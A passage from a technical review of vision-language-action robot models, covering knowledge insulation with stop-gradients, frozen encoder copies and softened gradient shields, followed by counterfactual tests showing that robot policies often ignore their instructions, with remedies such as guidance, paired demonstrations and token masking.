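If the backbone must learn from robot data, researchers still have to choose which training signal reaches it. In May 2025, Physical Intelligence argued in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) that the action expert is a bad source of that signal, at least at the start of training. The paper proposes a remedy called knowledge insulation.

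Training adjusts each weight using the gradient, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the loss. The gradient of the action expert's loss passes back through the expert into the backbone, so the gradient that reaches the backbone depends on the expert's weights, which start out random.

A toy version shows why that matters. Reduce the backbone's output to one number $h$ and the expert to one weight $w$, so that the predicted movement is $wh$, and let $u$ be the correct movement. The loss and its gradient for $h$ are

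$$
L=(wh-u)^2,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}=2w\,(wh-u)
$$

Suppose that $h=1$ and $u=1$. The backbone's output is fine, and the expert only has to learn $w=1$. If $w$ starts at −0.5, the gradient with respect to $h$ is $2(-0.5)(-1.5)=1.5$, and training lowers $h$. If $w$ starts at 0.5, the gradient is −0.5, and training raises $h$. The direction depends on the expert's random initial weight, even though $h$ was already fine. The gradient shrinks as $w$ approaches 1, but by then $h$ has moved.

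In a real system, $h$ stands for vectors that also encode what "red mug" refers to. Driess and colleagues suggest that this kind of interference is the likely reason robots with an action expert often ignore their instructions, but they did not measure it directly. In one test, a person told a robot to put a spoon in a bin. The robot was running the π0 model, whose backbone is trained through the action expert, and it picked up a piece of rubbish instead.

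### The stop-gradient

The remedy uses an operation called stop-gradient, written $\mathrm{sg}$. In the forward pass it returns its input unchanged, so $\mathrm{sg}(x)=x$. In the backward pass its derivative is set to zero, so no gradient gets through.

The backbone and the expert exchange information only through attention. Let the subscript $b$ stand for backbone tokens and $a$ for action tokens, with $Q$, $K$ and $V$ for their queries, keys and values. Knowledge insulation computes the attention weights $P$ as

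$$
\begin{pmatrix}P_{bb}&0\\P_{ab}&P_{aa}\end{pmatrix}
=\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\begin{pmatrix}Q_bK_b^{\top}&0\\Q_a\,\mathrm{sg}(K_b)^{\top}&Q_aK_a^{\top}\end{pmatrix}+A\right)
$$

The mask $A$ blocks attention from backbone tokens to action tokens, which is why the top right corner of the result is zero. The bottom left corner, $P_{ab}$, holds the weights with which action tokens attend to the picture and the instruction. The action tokens then receive

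$$
E_a=P_{ab}\,\mathrm{sg}(V_b)+P_{aa}V_a
$$

For the kitchen robot, an action token's query can still match the key of a patch on the red mug, and the token then takes up that patch's value. $Q_a$ has no stop-gradient, so training can improve the query and make the expert better at finding the mug. But the expert's loss cannot change the patch's key or value, because every path from that loss to the backbone runs through $K_b$ or $V_b$ at some layer, and both have a stop-gradient. *FineART* (2026), which uses the same method for a two-armed robot, derives from this that the loss has zero gradient for all backbone weights, including those in the earliest layers.

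Blocking the gradient on its own would leave the backbone learning nothing from the robot recordings, as if it were frozen. Driess and colleagues therefore consider the stop-gradient sensible only if the backbone also learns to predict actions. They convert each recorded series of movements into FAST tokens and train the backbone to predict them with its ordinary next-token loss. The gradient from this loss reaches the backbone through its own pretrained output layer, without passing through the randomly initialized expert.

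The system therefore learns every movement twice, as tokens in the backbone and as continuous numbers in the expert. The attention mask keeps the two versions apart, because otherwise the expert could copy the answer from the tokens during training and would then fail at deployment, when the robot skips the tokens and uses only the expert. Training on both kinds of action adds about 20% to the computation per step. The system also co-trains on captions, questions about images and object locations.

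### What insulation achieved

Driess and colleagues tested their models mostly on real robots, with ten episodes per task for each policy. Freezing the whole backbone scored 0% in tests that included folding shirts. This was worse than the result in VLM4VLA, where only the image encoder was frozen and the language layers could still adapt.

Insulation sped up training: π0 needed 7.5 times as many steps as the insulated model to reach similar performance at clearing a table. A version that outputs only FAST tokens learned as quickly as the insulated model and followed instructions well, but it took about twice as long to clear the table because it needed about 750 milliseconds to generate one second of movement.

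The results on following instructions are more mixed. One task was to open a kitchen drawer and put the right objects into it, in a kitchen absent from training. Policies that let the expert's gradient into the backbone had trouble following the instructions, and blocking it with a stop-gradient fixed much of the problem. But a policy without the stop-gradient also followed instructions well when the team co-trained it on captions and questions. On the table-clearing task, that policy did well when all the data came from one type of robot but fell behind when the data came from many types. Co-training and the stop-gradient thus seem to be partly interchangeable ways to protect the backbone.

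Co-training on web data such as captions mattered most for objects missing from the robot's training data. When a mobile robot had to move such objects from a counter into an open drawer, co-training was particularly important for choosing the right object. The stop-gradient keeps the backbone from forgetting what it already knows, but doesn't teach it about new objects.

On DROID, a set of tabletop tasks in unfamiliar surroundings, the insulated model scored 0.55, π0 scored 0.49 and the tokens-only model scored 0.45, each with an error of ±0.09. These ranges overlap, so the ranking could be due to chance. On LIBERO the insulated model scored within 1.2 points of π0 in all four standard sets of tasks. In the set with the longest tasks it scored 85.8%, well below the 94.5% scored by OpenVLA-OFT, an earlier model that predicts continuous movements without an expert. The advantage of insulation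 therefore shows mainly in real-robot tests that require attention to the instruction, which had only ten episodes per task. Driess and colleagues also say that instruction following remains far from perfect, probably because of shortcuts in the training data.

Other teams report similar damage. *LabVLA* (2026), on a model for laboratory robots, found the backbone's vectors less reliable when the expert's loss trained the backbone directly. *Wiring Matters* (2026) describes a related case, a robot model with an extra output that predicts how objects can be handled. With a stop-gradient between this output and the backbone, the policy averaged 96.2% on LIBERO. Without one it averaged 85.5%, which was 7.6 points below the same model with no extra output. Scores stayed at 100% on tasks where the target object was easy to identify, but fell on tasks where the robot had to use the instruction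 to tell possible targets apart.

### Keeping a frozen copy

Insulation changes which signal reaches the backbone. In *Enhancing Generalization in Vision–Language–Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations*, Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2025) instead proposed keeping a frozen copy of the encoder alongside a trainable one.

They first looked for damage caused by training on robot data. They fitted linear probes to the image encoders of OpenVLA and π0, before and after that training, to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The probes did worse after the robot training, and the encoders' representations of different classes overlapped more. Replacing "pick" with a synonym in the instruction also reduced OpenVLA's success rate at picking up a can from 36.7% to 12.1%.

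Their remedy gives the language model both sets of vectors for picture $o$, joined end to end:

$$
z=[\,\phi_{\text{frozen}}(o)\,\|\,\phi_{\text{train}}(o)\,]
$$

The joined vector contains at least as much information about the right action as the frozen half, so whatever the web-trained encoder captured stays available while the other half is trained on movement. OpenVLA already has two encoders, so the team froze one. π0 has only one, so they copied it. They combined this with writing movements as ordinary digits and co-training on images and text.

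They tested the changes separately for OpenVLA in simulation, with 300 episodes for each of four tasks.

| Changes to OpenVLA | Familiar scenes | Altered scenes | Reworded "pick up the can" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0% | 52.4% | 12.1% |
| Frozen and trainable encoders | 55.6% | – | – |
| Digits and co-training | 78.2% | 73.1% | 62.5% |
| All three | 78.5% | 76.6% | 84.5% |

Used alone, the pair of encoders added 20 points in familiar scenes. Combined with the other two changes, it added nothing there and 3.5 points in scenes with different lighting, textures and clutter, which is close to the margin of error. It added 22 points on reworded instructions for the can, but lowered the score on reworded instructions by 4 points in a second task, moving one object near another. In the first row, the original OpenVLA oddly did better in altered scenes than in familiar ones, so the 35.0% baseline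 and the 20-point gain measured from it are both doubtful.

The team then ran 25 trials of each of 12 tasks on a real arm. All three changes together raised OpenVLA's average score from 11% to 25% and π0's from 9% to 30%. The scores more than doubled but were still low. This test didn't isolate the effect of the encoders, and for π0 the team also replaced the flow-matching expert with digits. The changes also slowed the robots, with OpenVLA taking 2.3 seconds for each movement instead of 1.5 on old graphics cards.

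### Softer shields and complete separation

A builder can also let a fraction of the expert's gradient through. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) writes this as an operation on the backbone's vector $h$:

$$
\mathrm{KI}(h)=\gamma h+(1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{sg}(h),\qquad 0\le\gamma\le1
$$

In the forward pass the two terms add up to $h$, so the expert's input stays the same. In the backward pass only the first term has a derivative, so the gradient is multiplied by $\gamma$. Setting $\gamma=0$ gives full insulation, and $\gamma=1$ gives none. In the toy example, $\gamma=0.1$ reduces the misguided push from 1.5 to 0.15.

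Ye and colleagues use the same idea in GigaBrain-0.7. Their backbone receives the full gradient from predicting words and action tokens, plus a reduced share of the expert's:

$$
\nabla_{\theta}\mathcal L=\nabla_{\theta}\mathcal L_{\text{tokens}}+\alpha\,\nabla_{\theta}\mathcal L_{\text{flow}},\qquad 0<\alpha<1
$$

The softened shield is meant to let the backbone's visual vectors adapt to precise movement without losing their general use. GigaBrain-0.7 did better than π0.5 after training on the same tasks, but it also had over 37,000 hours of training data and a separate model that predicts future images, so the result is weak evidence about the softened shield. The factor also stays constant throughout training, although the argument from random weights applies mainly to the beginning. A factor that starts near zero and rises as the expert improves would fit that argument better.

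*AEGIS* (2026) lets the whole gradient through but constrains it layer by layer, using the stored mean and variance of the backbone's original activations. Its experiments keep the image encoder of PaliGemma 2 frozen, which looks risky because the earlier PaliGemma did badly with a frozen encoder in VLM4VLA's experiments.

In the most separated designs, the two parts exchange no training signal. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) counts this as a broad form of insulation and gives OG-VLA as an example. A vision-language model chooses the next point for the gripper to move to, software paints that point onto the picture, and a separately trained expert turns the marked picture into movements. Developers can then improve the vision-language model without any robot recordings. But the expert receives only the parts of a plan that can be drawn on the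 picture, such as where on a mug's handle the gripper should go.

### The objection that shielding loosens meaning from control

In *Igniting VLMs toward the Embodied Space*, Zhai, Liu and colleagues (2025) at X Square Robot, which makes the WALL-OSS model, object to insulation on principle. They accept that attaching an action part to a pretrained model and fine-tuning it can erode what the model knew. But they think keeping the parts loosely coupled limits how closely meaning and control are linked, because vision and language then serve only as side information for the movements. They add that vision-language models understand physical space poorly to begin with, so insulating them also preserves that weakness.

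WALL-OSS keeps the gradient from its action part out of the pretrained backbone until the last stage of training. The backbone first learns to answer questions about robot scenes and to predict FAST tokens. The developers then freeze it and train the action part, which produces continuous movements. Finally, they unfreeze the backbone and train everything together. By then the action part is no longer random, which removes the specific danger in the toy example.

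Hancock, Li and colleagues at NVIDIA tested this dispute in *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* (November 2026). They point out that Physical Intelligence had tested insulating the backbone from the action expert's gradient only together with action tokens. Work on Wall-OSS-0.5, a later model in the X Square series, had favoured letting the gradient through, but the model also differed in data, starting weights and training. They therefore varied independently whether the backbone learns to predict action tokens and whether the expert's gradient reaches it, while keeping data, architecture, and co-training on images and text the same.

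Most of these experiments used a driving model whose backbone was Qwen3-VL 2B. The model drove through 827 simulated scenes five times each and was scored on the share of the route it completed. The experiments also compared training the backbone and expert together from the start with giving either one a head start of 100,000 steps. The manipulation experiments used rebuilt versions of π0.5 and another robot model, MolmoAct2, and measured average progress over 50 attempts at each of three simulated kitchen tasks.

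| Test | Tokens, gradient blocked | Tokens, gradient allowed | No tokens, gradient blocked | No tokens, gradient allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, trained together | 60.0% | 70.3% | 42.5% | 60.1% |
| Driving, backbone first | 64.8% | 64.6% | 55.5% | 58.7% |
| Driving, expert first | 59.7% | 62.5% | 53.8% | 60.4% |
| Rebuilt π0.5 | 19.5% | 30.7% | 10.3% | 32.9% |
| Rebuilt MolmoAct2 | 22.0% | 24.3% | 14.5% | 36.5% |

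Blocking the gradient without action tokens was the worst choice in every row. This confirms the condition Physical Intelligence attached to its method. The result matters in practice because Hancock and colleagues list two recent driving models, Qwen-Drive-1.0 and UniDriveVLA, that block the gradient or freeze the backbone without predicting action tokens.

With action tokens, letting the gradient through clearly helped in two rows and made little or no difference in the others. When the backbone learned action tokens first and the expert came later, as in the original π0.5 schedule, insulation and letting the gradient through tied on driving progress.

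The result also depended on how the team evaluated the model. When they only compared its predicted path with a human driver's, blocking the gradient worked as well as allowing it, provided there were action tokens. The gain in progress from allowing it appeared when the model had to drive and deal with the results of its own earlier movements. On the staged schedules with action tokens, however, models that let the gradient through had more at-fault collisions.

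Letting the gradient through didn't cause the feared damage to language. The driving model also writes a short reason for its actions, and a separate model judged whether each reason matched a reference. With action tokens and joint training from the start, 64.7% of reasons matched when the gradient was blocked and 64.9% when it was allowed. About half of the training batches held ordinary images and text, which probably protected the backbone. Driess and colleagues had found the same when they co-trained on captions.

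These results don't overturn the case for insulation. Each condition had only one training run, and there were no tests on a physical robot. The objection to the expert's gradient was that it makes robots stop following instructions, but each kitchen scene had a single task, so a policy could do well by inferring the task from the scene. The rebuilt π0.5 also learned mainly from a 350-hour dataset, compared with more than 10,000 hours for the original, whose published version reached 40.0% under a different test procedure. When robot data is scarce, the backbone may need all the training signal about movement that is available, including the expert's gradient.

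The 10.7-point drop caused by an outside gradient in *Wiring Matters* can be reconciled with this. That gradient came from an extra output that predicted how objects can be handled, which is only indirectly related to the movements being scored. The expert's gradient comes from the movements themselves. A side task's gradient can therefore make the backbone less suited to the robot's job, while the expert's gradient can also make it more suited.

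### What the matched comparisons isolate

These experiments vary how training on robot movements changes weights pretrained on web data. Across them, a pretrained part does badly if it never gets a training signal from movements. That signal can come from action tokens, the action expert or both, and it can come before the policy is built. Whether to shield the backbone from the expert's gradients matters less, and the answer depends on the training schedule, the amount of robot data and how much the task relies on language.

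These experiments don't isolate the effect of training vision and language separately, because the backbones had already learned from images and text together. PaliGemma's encoder had that joint training and still failed when frozen, so learning to link pictures to words evidently wasn't enough to prepare it for controlling an arm. A direct test would train two backbones of equal size on the same robot data with the same schedule, one made by joining an image-only and a text-only model and the other trained on images and text from the start.

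The experiments don't test situated learning either, since none of the policies in these comparisons learned from its own mistakes.

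## Tests of whether robot policies follow the instruction

A robot that has learned a shortcut can put the red mug in the sink when asked without following the instruction, so its success rate doesn't show whether it follows instructions. In a counterfactual test, researchers keep the scene the same, give the robot a different instruction that it could carry out there, and check whether its action changes. In these tests, the robots usually carried on with the old task, even though developers had trained most of the models on images, instructions and actions together.

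### Same scene, different request

*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) introduced LIBERO-CF, a set of 50 new tasks in the scenes of the LIBERO benchmark. Some instructions name a different object, some name an object that had only been part of the background, and 15 name objects absent from the robot's fine-tuning data. The team recorded whether the gripper touched the requested object, whether the robot completed the request, and how often it completed the task it had originally learned in that scene.

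| Model | Success on ordinary LIBERO | Touched the requested object | Completed the request | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

On 15 of the tasks, the team then removed the object that the robot had learned to pick up. Average success across the three models rose from 20% to 40%, so the familiar object had been distracting the robots. They still failed 60% of the time, which suggests that they also had trouble finding or handling the new objects.

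With the instruction blanked out on ordinary LIBERO tasks, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 69.1% of the time and π0.5 51.7%, but π0 only 18.5%. π0 evidently needed its instruction, yet it was slightly worse than π0.5 at following a new one.

In October, Jiang, Cao and colleagues ran a stricter version of this test in *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026). They changed only the word for the object in the instruction, and every alternative was visible, within reach and familiar from training. In simulation, four policies went for the old object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. On a real robot, π0.5 did so in 80.8% of trials and GR00T N1.7 in 94.2%. Two of the four policies were world-action models, so learning to predict future images didn't solve the problem.

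Other benchmarks are now designed to include this ambiguity. *RoboFollow* (2026) uses scenes in which the image alone doesn't determine what the robot should do. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) introduces RoboTwin-IF, which pairs instructions that differ in only one respect, such as which of its two arms the robot must use.

### Policies trained without any instruction

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained the same robot model twice, once with instructions and once without. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, the model trained without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time and the other 47.8%. Each score comes from 1,200 trials, so a gap this small could be chance.

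They repeated the comparison on the four sets of LIBERO tasks:

| LIBERO set | Trained with instructions | Trained without |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three sets, each scene has one task. In Goal, ten tasks share a scene, so a policy without instructions should succeed about one time in ten, and it did. The normal model used its instructions well in Goal, where only the instructions identified the task.

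Policies trained without instructions also did poorly in unfamiliar surroundings. A model trained this way on real-robot recordings predicted the recorded movements fairly well (a loss of 0.13, against 0.08 with instructions), but it almost never succeeded in SimplerEnv, a simulation that looks different from the recordings.

### Why the scene can stand in for the instruction

Suppose a robot learns in two kitchens. In the white kitchen, the sink is on the right, the shelf is straight ahead, and every demonstration puts the mug in the sink. In the green kitchen, the shelf is on the left, the sink is straight ahead, and every demonstration puts the mug on the shelf. A policy might learn a movement for each kitchen, learn a movement for each instruction, or look for the place named in the instruction and go there.

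| Kitchen and request | Demonstrated? | Movement learned by kitchen | Movement learned by instruction | Correct movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, "sink" | Yes | Right | Right | Right |
| Green, "shelf" | Yes | Left | Left | Left |
| White, "shelf" | No | Right | Left | Ahead |
| Green, "sink" | No | Left | Right | Ahead |

All three policies fit the demonstrations perfectly, so the training loss can't tell them apart. Lian and colleagues express this with conditional mutual information. With $V$ for the scene, $L$ for the instruction and $A$ for the action,

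$$
I(A;L\mid V)\le H(L\mid V)
$$

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene. In the two kitchens that uncertainty is zero, so the instruction adds no information about the action. If the mug had gone on the shelf in half the white-kitchen demonstrations, the uncertainty there would be one bit, and a policy that ignored the instruction would be wrong half the time.

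This explains why training allows the shortcut, but not why it so often favours the scene over the words. A small model by Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *SCAP*, suggests a reason. Let $Z$ be a cue in the picture and $D$ a cue in the instruction, each either $+1$ or $-1$ and always equal in training. The correct action is $D$, and the model predicts $aZ+dD$, so any weights with $a+d=1$ fit the data. If the picture's signal is $\kappa$ times as strong as the instruction's, training from zero ends at

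$$
a=\frac{\kappa^2}{\kappa^2+1},\qquad d=\frac{1}{\kappa^2+1}
$$

At $\kappa=2$ the weights are 0.8 on the scene and 0.2 on the instruction. If the instruction changes to $D=-1$ while the scene stays at $Z=+1$, the prediction is $0.8-0.2=0.6$, so the robot still moves in the original direction, but more weakly.

In robot data, images provide a much stronger signal than instructions, partly because each recording has many images and usually only one instruction. *LA4VLA* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that image tokens within the network also often outnumber instruction tokens by ten or a hundred to one.

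### When a word triggers a memorised movement

A policy can also make the opposite mistake and choose a movement from the instruction alone, ignoring the scene. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a clear case from April. A robot had to grasp one of two objects, placed one above the other, and the instruction identified the object by position or colour. The test paired these words with arrangements they had not appeared with in training.

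| Model | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |

Guessing would score 50%, so GR00T N1.6, at 5%, was reliably choosing the wrong object. In training, "red" had always gone with a downward movement, and the model moved down for "red" even when the red object was on top. A model that only confused which colour belonged to which object (the binding problem) would have scored near 50%. Being-H0.5 mostly took the upper object. π0.5 often stalled, possibly because the word and the picture prompted opposite movements. The scores are in steps of five points, so each probably comes from only about 20 trials.

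The same work tested new sequences of familiar steps. The three models learned to pack a burger followed by either fries or a drink, and were then tested on packing fries followed by a drink. None succeeded more than 15% of the time, and they tended to reach for the burger first.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, separated the two shortcuts in November. They used five LIBERO tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. When they swapped the requested object with another one and kept the instruction, five of six models closed at the object's old place in 796 of 800 trials and never on the object itself. They then kept the scene and requested a different object, choosing cases that reveal which shortcut a model uses:

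| Model | Usual place for that scene | Old place of the requested object | Requested object |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| TurboVLA | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 84% | 15% | 0% |
| π0-FAST | 2% | 96% | 0% |
| π0 | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 18% | 79% | 1% |

The first three models had learned to act from the scene, and the π models from the instruction, which explains why π0 needed its instruction in Fang and colleagues' test and still failed. The result for π0.5 is hard to reconcile with Jiang and colleagues' finding that it went to the scene's original object 86.5% of the time. LIBERO's object tasks put the target object in only two places, so an arm heading for the new object's usual place can end up at the old object. This can explain at most part of the discrepancy, because Jiang and colleagues recorded almost no trials in which π0.5 went for a third object.

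Action tokens in π0.5 can read the instruction both directly and through image tokens that have taken up the object's name. Zhang, Li and colleagues blocked each route in turn in 200 trials with swapped objects. By a strict count, the unmodified model reached the moved object 29 times. Blocking the image route reduced this to zero, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. So π0.5 could locate the object, and this influenced the arm, but the direct route usually overrode it. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route left 199 of 200 reaches intact, because the object was in its usual place.

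In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that robot policies' mistakes in following instructions are rarely chaotic. In 381 trials with altered scenes or instructions, π0.5 repeated the original task 52% of the time and did another task from its training 15% of the time. Only 4% of trials showed no coherent movement. In nine trials, they swapped two objects and shifted them by 10 cm. Each time, the arm adjusted to the shift but went to the object that had taken the requested object's place. The instruction had already selected the movement, and vision guided its details.

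### Amplifying the effect of the instruction

Fang and colleagues proposed a remedy that needs no new demonstrations. They applied the guidance that SIMA's developers had used in video games to the movements a policy predicts with and without the instruction:

$$
a_{\text{guided}}=a_{\text{without}}+\omega\,(a_{\text{with}}-a_{\text{without}})
$$

Suppose the familiar mug stands 10 cm to the right and the requested one 10 cm to the left. The policy moves 10 cm right without an instruction and 4 cm right with one. At $\omega=1.5$ the guided movement is 1 cm right, and at $\omega=3$ it is 8 cm left, close to the requested mug. At $\omega=4$ it overshoots to 14 cm left. Fang and colleagues likewise found that too much guidance made movements inaccurate, and that OpenVLA-OFT, which relied most on the scene, needed more guidance than the π models.

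On LIBERO-CF, guidance raised the share of trials in which π0.5 touched the requested object from 30.8% to 40.5%. When a second policy, trained without instructions, supplied $a_{\text{without}}$, that share rose to 46.3%, completed requests rose from 13.2% to 21.7%, and completions of the old task fell from 60.9% to 36.2%. The fall was almost three times the gain in completed requests, so guidance often stopped the robot from completing the old task without getting it to complete the requested one. On a real arm, guidance raised success by 17.2 percentage points on average. The two computations increased the time per decision from 80 to about 130 milliseconds.

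Guidance can make results worse when the instruction itself triggers the wrong movement. In Zhang, Li and colleagues' tests with moved objects, guidance lowered the rate at which π0.5 reached the right object from 62.6% to 61.1%. When the object was a tin of alphabet soup, π0.5 reached it in 5 of 50 trials with guidance, down from 21. Guidance also cut success on ordinary LIBERO tasks from 96.7% to 87.7%.

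Their alternative treats the two routes separately. Let $v$ be the direction that the action expert predicts during flow matching. Blocking the route through the image changes it by $v_g$, and blocking the direct route changes it by $v_d$. The method then uses

$$
\tilde v=v+5v_g-v_d
$$

which strengthens the first effect and removes the second. In one set of tasks with moved objects, success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%, and ordinary LIBERO success stayed at 95.2%. The team chose the weight of 5 on some of the starting positions that they later used for evaluation, which may flatter the result slightly. On three parts of LIBERO-CF, the two kinds of guidance were about equally successful, at 18.2% and 17.9%.

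Lian and colleagues build a similar contrast into training. Their loss rewards the policy when the action carries information about the instruction that the scene doesn't:

$$
\log\frac{P(L\mid A,V)}{P(L\mid V)}
$$

In the two kitchens, the scene determines the instruction, so both probabilities are 1, the logarithm is zero and the loss gives no training signal. The method can therefore help only where the scene doesn't fully determine the instruction, or where the network hasn't fully learned the pairing. The success rate rose from 47.8% to 52.6% on RoboCasa and from 55.2% to 66.5% on SimplerEnv. On a real arm that had learned to pick up four different vegetables in one scene, it rose from 59.2% to 80.8%, measured over 120 trials.

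### Demonstrations that make the instruction necessary

A more direct remedy is to add the missing combinations to the data. Fang and colleagues trained a real robot arm on 20 demonstrations of the usual task in each scene and zero, one or two of each alternative task. They then tested four of the alternatives, with ten trials each.

| Demonstrations of each alternative | π0.5 | π0.5 with guidance |
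|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

With two examples of each alternative task, π0.5 went from failing nearly every trial to succeeding in about half, even though the usual task still had ten times as many examples.

This makes the policy attend to the instruction, but a word can still trigger a fixed movement. To prevent this, Chen, Hou and colleagues paired demonstrations that share an instruction but take place in different scenes and require different movements. In the kitchen example, they would move the sink. In LIBERO, they mirrored existing scenes, replayed the mirrored movements and kept the successful ones. Success with swapped objects rose from 36% to 59%. On a real arm, with 400 demonstrations for each method, success at new positions rose from 3 to 35 of 40 trials.

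The scenes in a pair must look clearly different. When the team mirrored one set of scenes front to back, the main landmarks stayed in similar parts of the picture, and success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%. The policy had to choose between two movements with little in the picture to show which was right.

Researchers can also relabel recordings they already have. Jiang and colleagues mention work by Glossop and colleagues that adds counterfactual pairs of instructions and actions to navigation data. Lin, Du and colleagues cut existing recordings into short pieces and gave each piece its own instruction, for pretraining without images.

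### Hiding the images, or hiding a bit of everything

Lin, Du and colleagues first showed that a picture can easily override an instruction. They trained a policy on short movements with instructions such as "move upward to approach the target". The policy moved in the right direction in 98% of 100 cases with the matching picture, 63% with no picture, and 35% with a picture taken from the opposite movement, which is worse than guessing.

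As a remedy, the team had a vision-language model divide 9,560 robot recordings into short segments and describe each movement without mentioning appearance. People then removed the poor segments, leaving 33,116 that averaged 46 frames, compared with 288 for the original recordings. The team trained a model with 1 billion parameters to predict the movements from the instruction and the robot's joint state, without images, and then fine-tuned it on complete data. They tested it on MetaWorld, a set of simulated tasks, and on a real arm.

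| Pretraining on the segments | MetaWorld | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 38.3% |
| With images | 79.8% | 48.3% |
| Without images | 83.0% | 81.7% |
| Both kinds mixed | 87.5% | 83.3% |

On the real arm, the robot had to press one of four buttons, put a book in one of three slots or place a drink in one of nine squares. The starting scene was the same for every target, so only the instruction identified the target. Leaving out the images raised success from 29 to 49 of 60 trials, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

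Lin, Lyu and colleagues object that training on one input at a time can damage a model's ability to combine the two. If the instruction is to pick up the cup that matches the plate, a model without images can't know the plate's colour, and a model without instructions can't know that colour matters. They illustrate the danger with a second small model. The correct action is the product $CH$ of a cue $C$ in the picture and a cue $H$ in the instruction. The model can multiply the cues only through a gate of strength $\max(u,0)$, and the number $u$ also affects an unrelated part of its output. While one cue is missing, training adjusts $u$ only for the sake of that other part, and $u$ falls over training time $T$ as

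$$
u(T)=\frac{1-c}{2}+\frac{1+c}{2}\,e^{-2\lambda T}
$$

Here $c>1$ and $\lambda>0$ are constants. With $c=3$, $u$ falls from 1 towards $-1$ and passes zero when $e^{-2\lambda T}=1/2$. The gate then shuts, and later training on complete inputs produces no signal that could reopen it. This result depends on one number serving both purposes, but a real network has many other ways to combine inputs. So the model shows that such damage is possible, but not that it happened to Lin, Du and colleagues' robots.

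The researchers' own method, SCAP, first trains the action expert on a frozen backbone with a random 30% of the image and instruction tokens hidden. A second stage trains the whole model on complete inputs. They compared this first stage with alternatives, using 1.2 million recordings and a backbone of 9 billion parameters. On four RoboCasa tasks, they also edited the instruction without changing the scene and counted how often the robot reached the new goal and how often it reached the old one.

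| First stage | RoboTwin 2.0 | RoboCasa | New goal | Old goal | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, complete inputs throughout | 42.1% | 47.0% | 27.3% | 32.1% | 51.7% |
| No images | 42.8% | 46.6% | 35.3% | 22.8% | 45.0% |
| No instructions | 50.2% | 47.4% | 31.1% | 35.2% | 63.3% |
| 30% of tokens hidden | 56.5% | 58.6% | 56.5% | 12.2% | 76.7% |

Random hiding was best on every measure. Pretraining without images barely raised the success rate, whereas Lin, Du and colleagues measured a 33-point gain on their own arm. The seven-point drop on the real arm is a difference of only four successes, 27 against 31 in 60 trials each. But in the tests with edited instructions, leaving out images did make the policies rely more on the words, so the teams disagree mainly about whether this makes robots more successful.

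Two differences in method may explain much of the gap. Lin, Lyu and colleagues used the same recordings for all their first stages, so their version without images probably lacked the short, relabelled segments. Someone who can't see the kitchen learns little about the movement from "put the red mug in the sink", but a lot from "lower the object". The real tasks also differed. If the buttons, slots and squares stayed in place between trials, a policy could succeed by memorising a movement for each instruction. Pretraining without images would help with that and might strengthen the instruction shortcut. Lin, Lyu and colleagues' hardest task was to assemble toy houses in matching or contrasting colours, which requires both the images and the instruction. Pretraining without images scored 35% on this task and random hiding scored 65%, with 20 trials each.

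### Separate encoders or the data?

Robot policies fail to follow instructions mostly because of their training data. Chen, Hou and colleagues raised a real arm's success at new positions from 8% to 88% by changing which demonstrations it learned from, without changing its encoder. Adding more of the same data did not solve the problem. Whether they trained on a quarter of the original LIBERO demonstrations or all of them, success with swapped objects or changed targets stayed at least 34 points below success on familiar tasks.

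There is also direct evidence that policies fail to use information that their pretrained parts supply. Jiang and colleagues trained linear probes on the policies' internal vectors, and the probes accurately identified the requested object even though the arm usually went to another one.

Zhang, Li and colleagues traced the loss of grounding through the π models, which all start from the PaliGemma backbone. When they moved an object, PaliGemma's attention from the object's name followed it. π0.5's attention did the same, both after its general robot training and after fine-tuning on LIBERO. π0 and π0-FAST had already lost this ability after the general robot training. π0.5 may have kept it because its training included web data or because its backbone was shielded from the action expert, but the team didn't test either explanation.

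The case against the encoders is strongest where a robot must tell similar or small objects apart. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* attributes this weakness to the small backbones and low-resolution images that fast control requires. On a test of locating objects from a description, shrinking a vision-language model from 8 to 2 billion parameters lowered its score from 27.5 to 6.0. Extra training raised the smaller model's score to 29.5, but limiting its input to a single image 224 pixels wide lowered the score to 7.5. These tests used questions about images, however, and the paper didn't compare robots that differed only in backbone size or resolution.

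Better use of the instruction also can't help with an object that the backbone doesn't recognise. When the target was a bottle of barbecue sauce, π0.5 attended little more to the bottle than to other objects, and neither strengthening the route through the image nor blocking the direct one improved its reaching. A better backbone might help here, perhaps one whose vision and language parts trained together for longer. None of these teams ran a counterfactual test on two policies that differed only in how long those parts had trained together.

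## Does training on more kinds of experience help robots in new situations?

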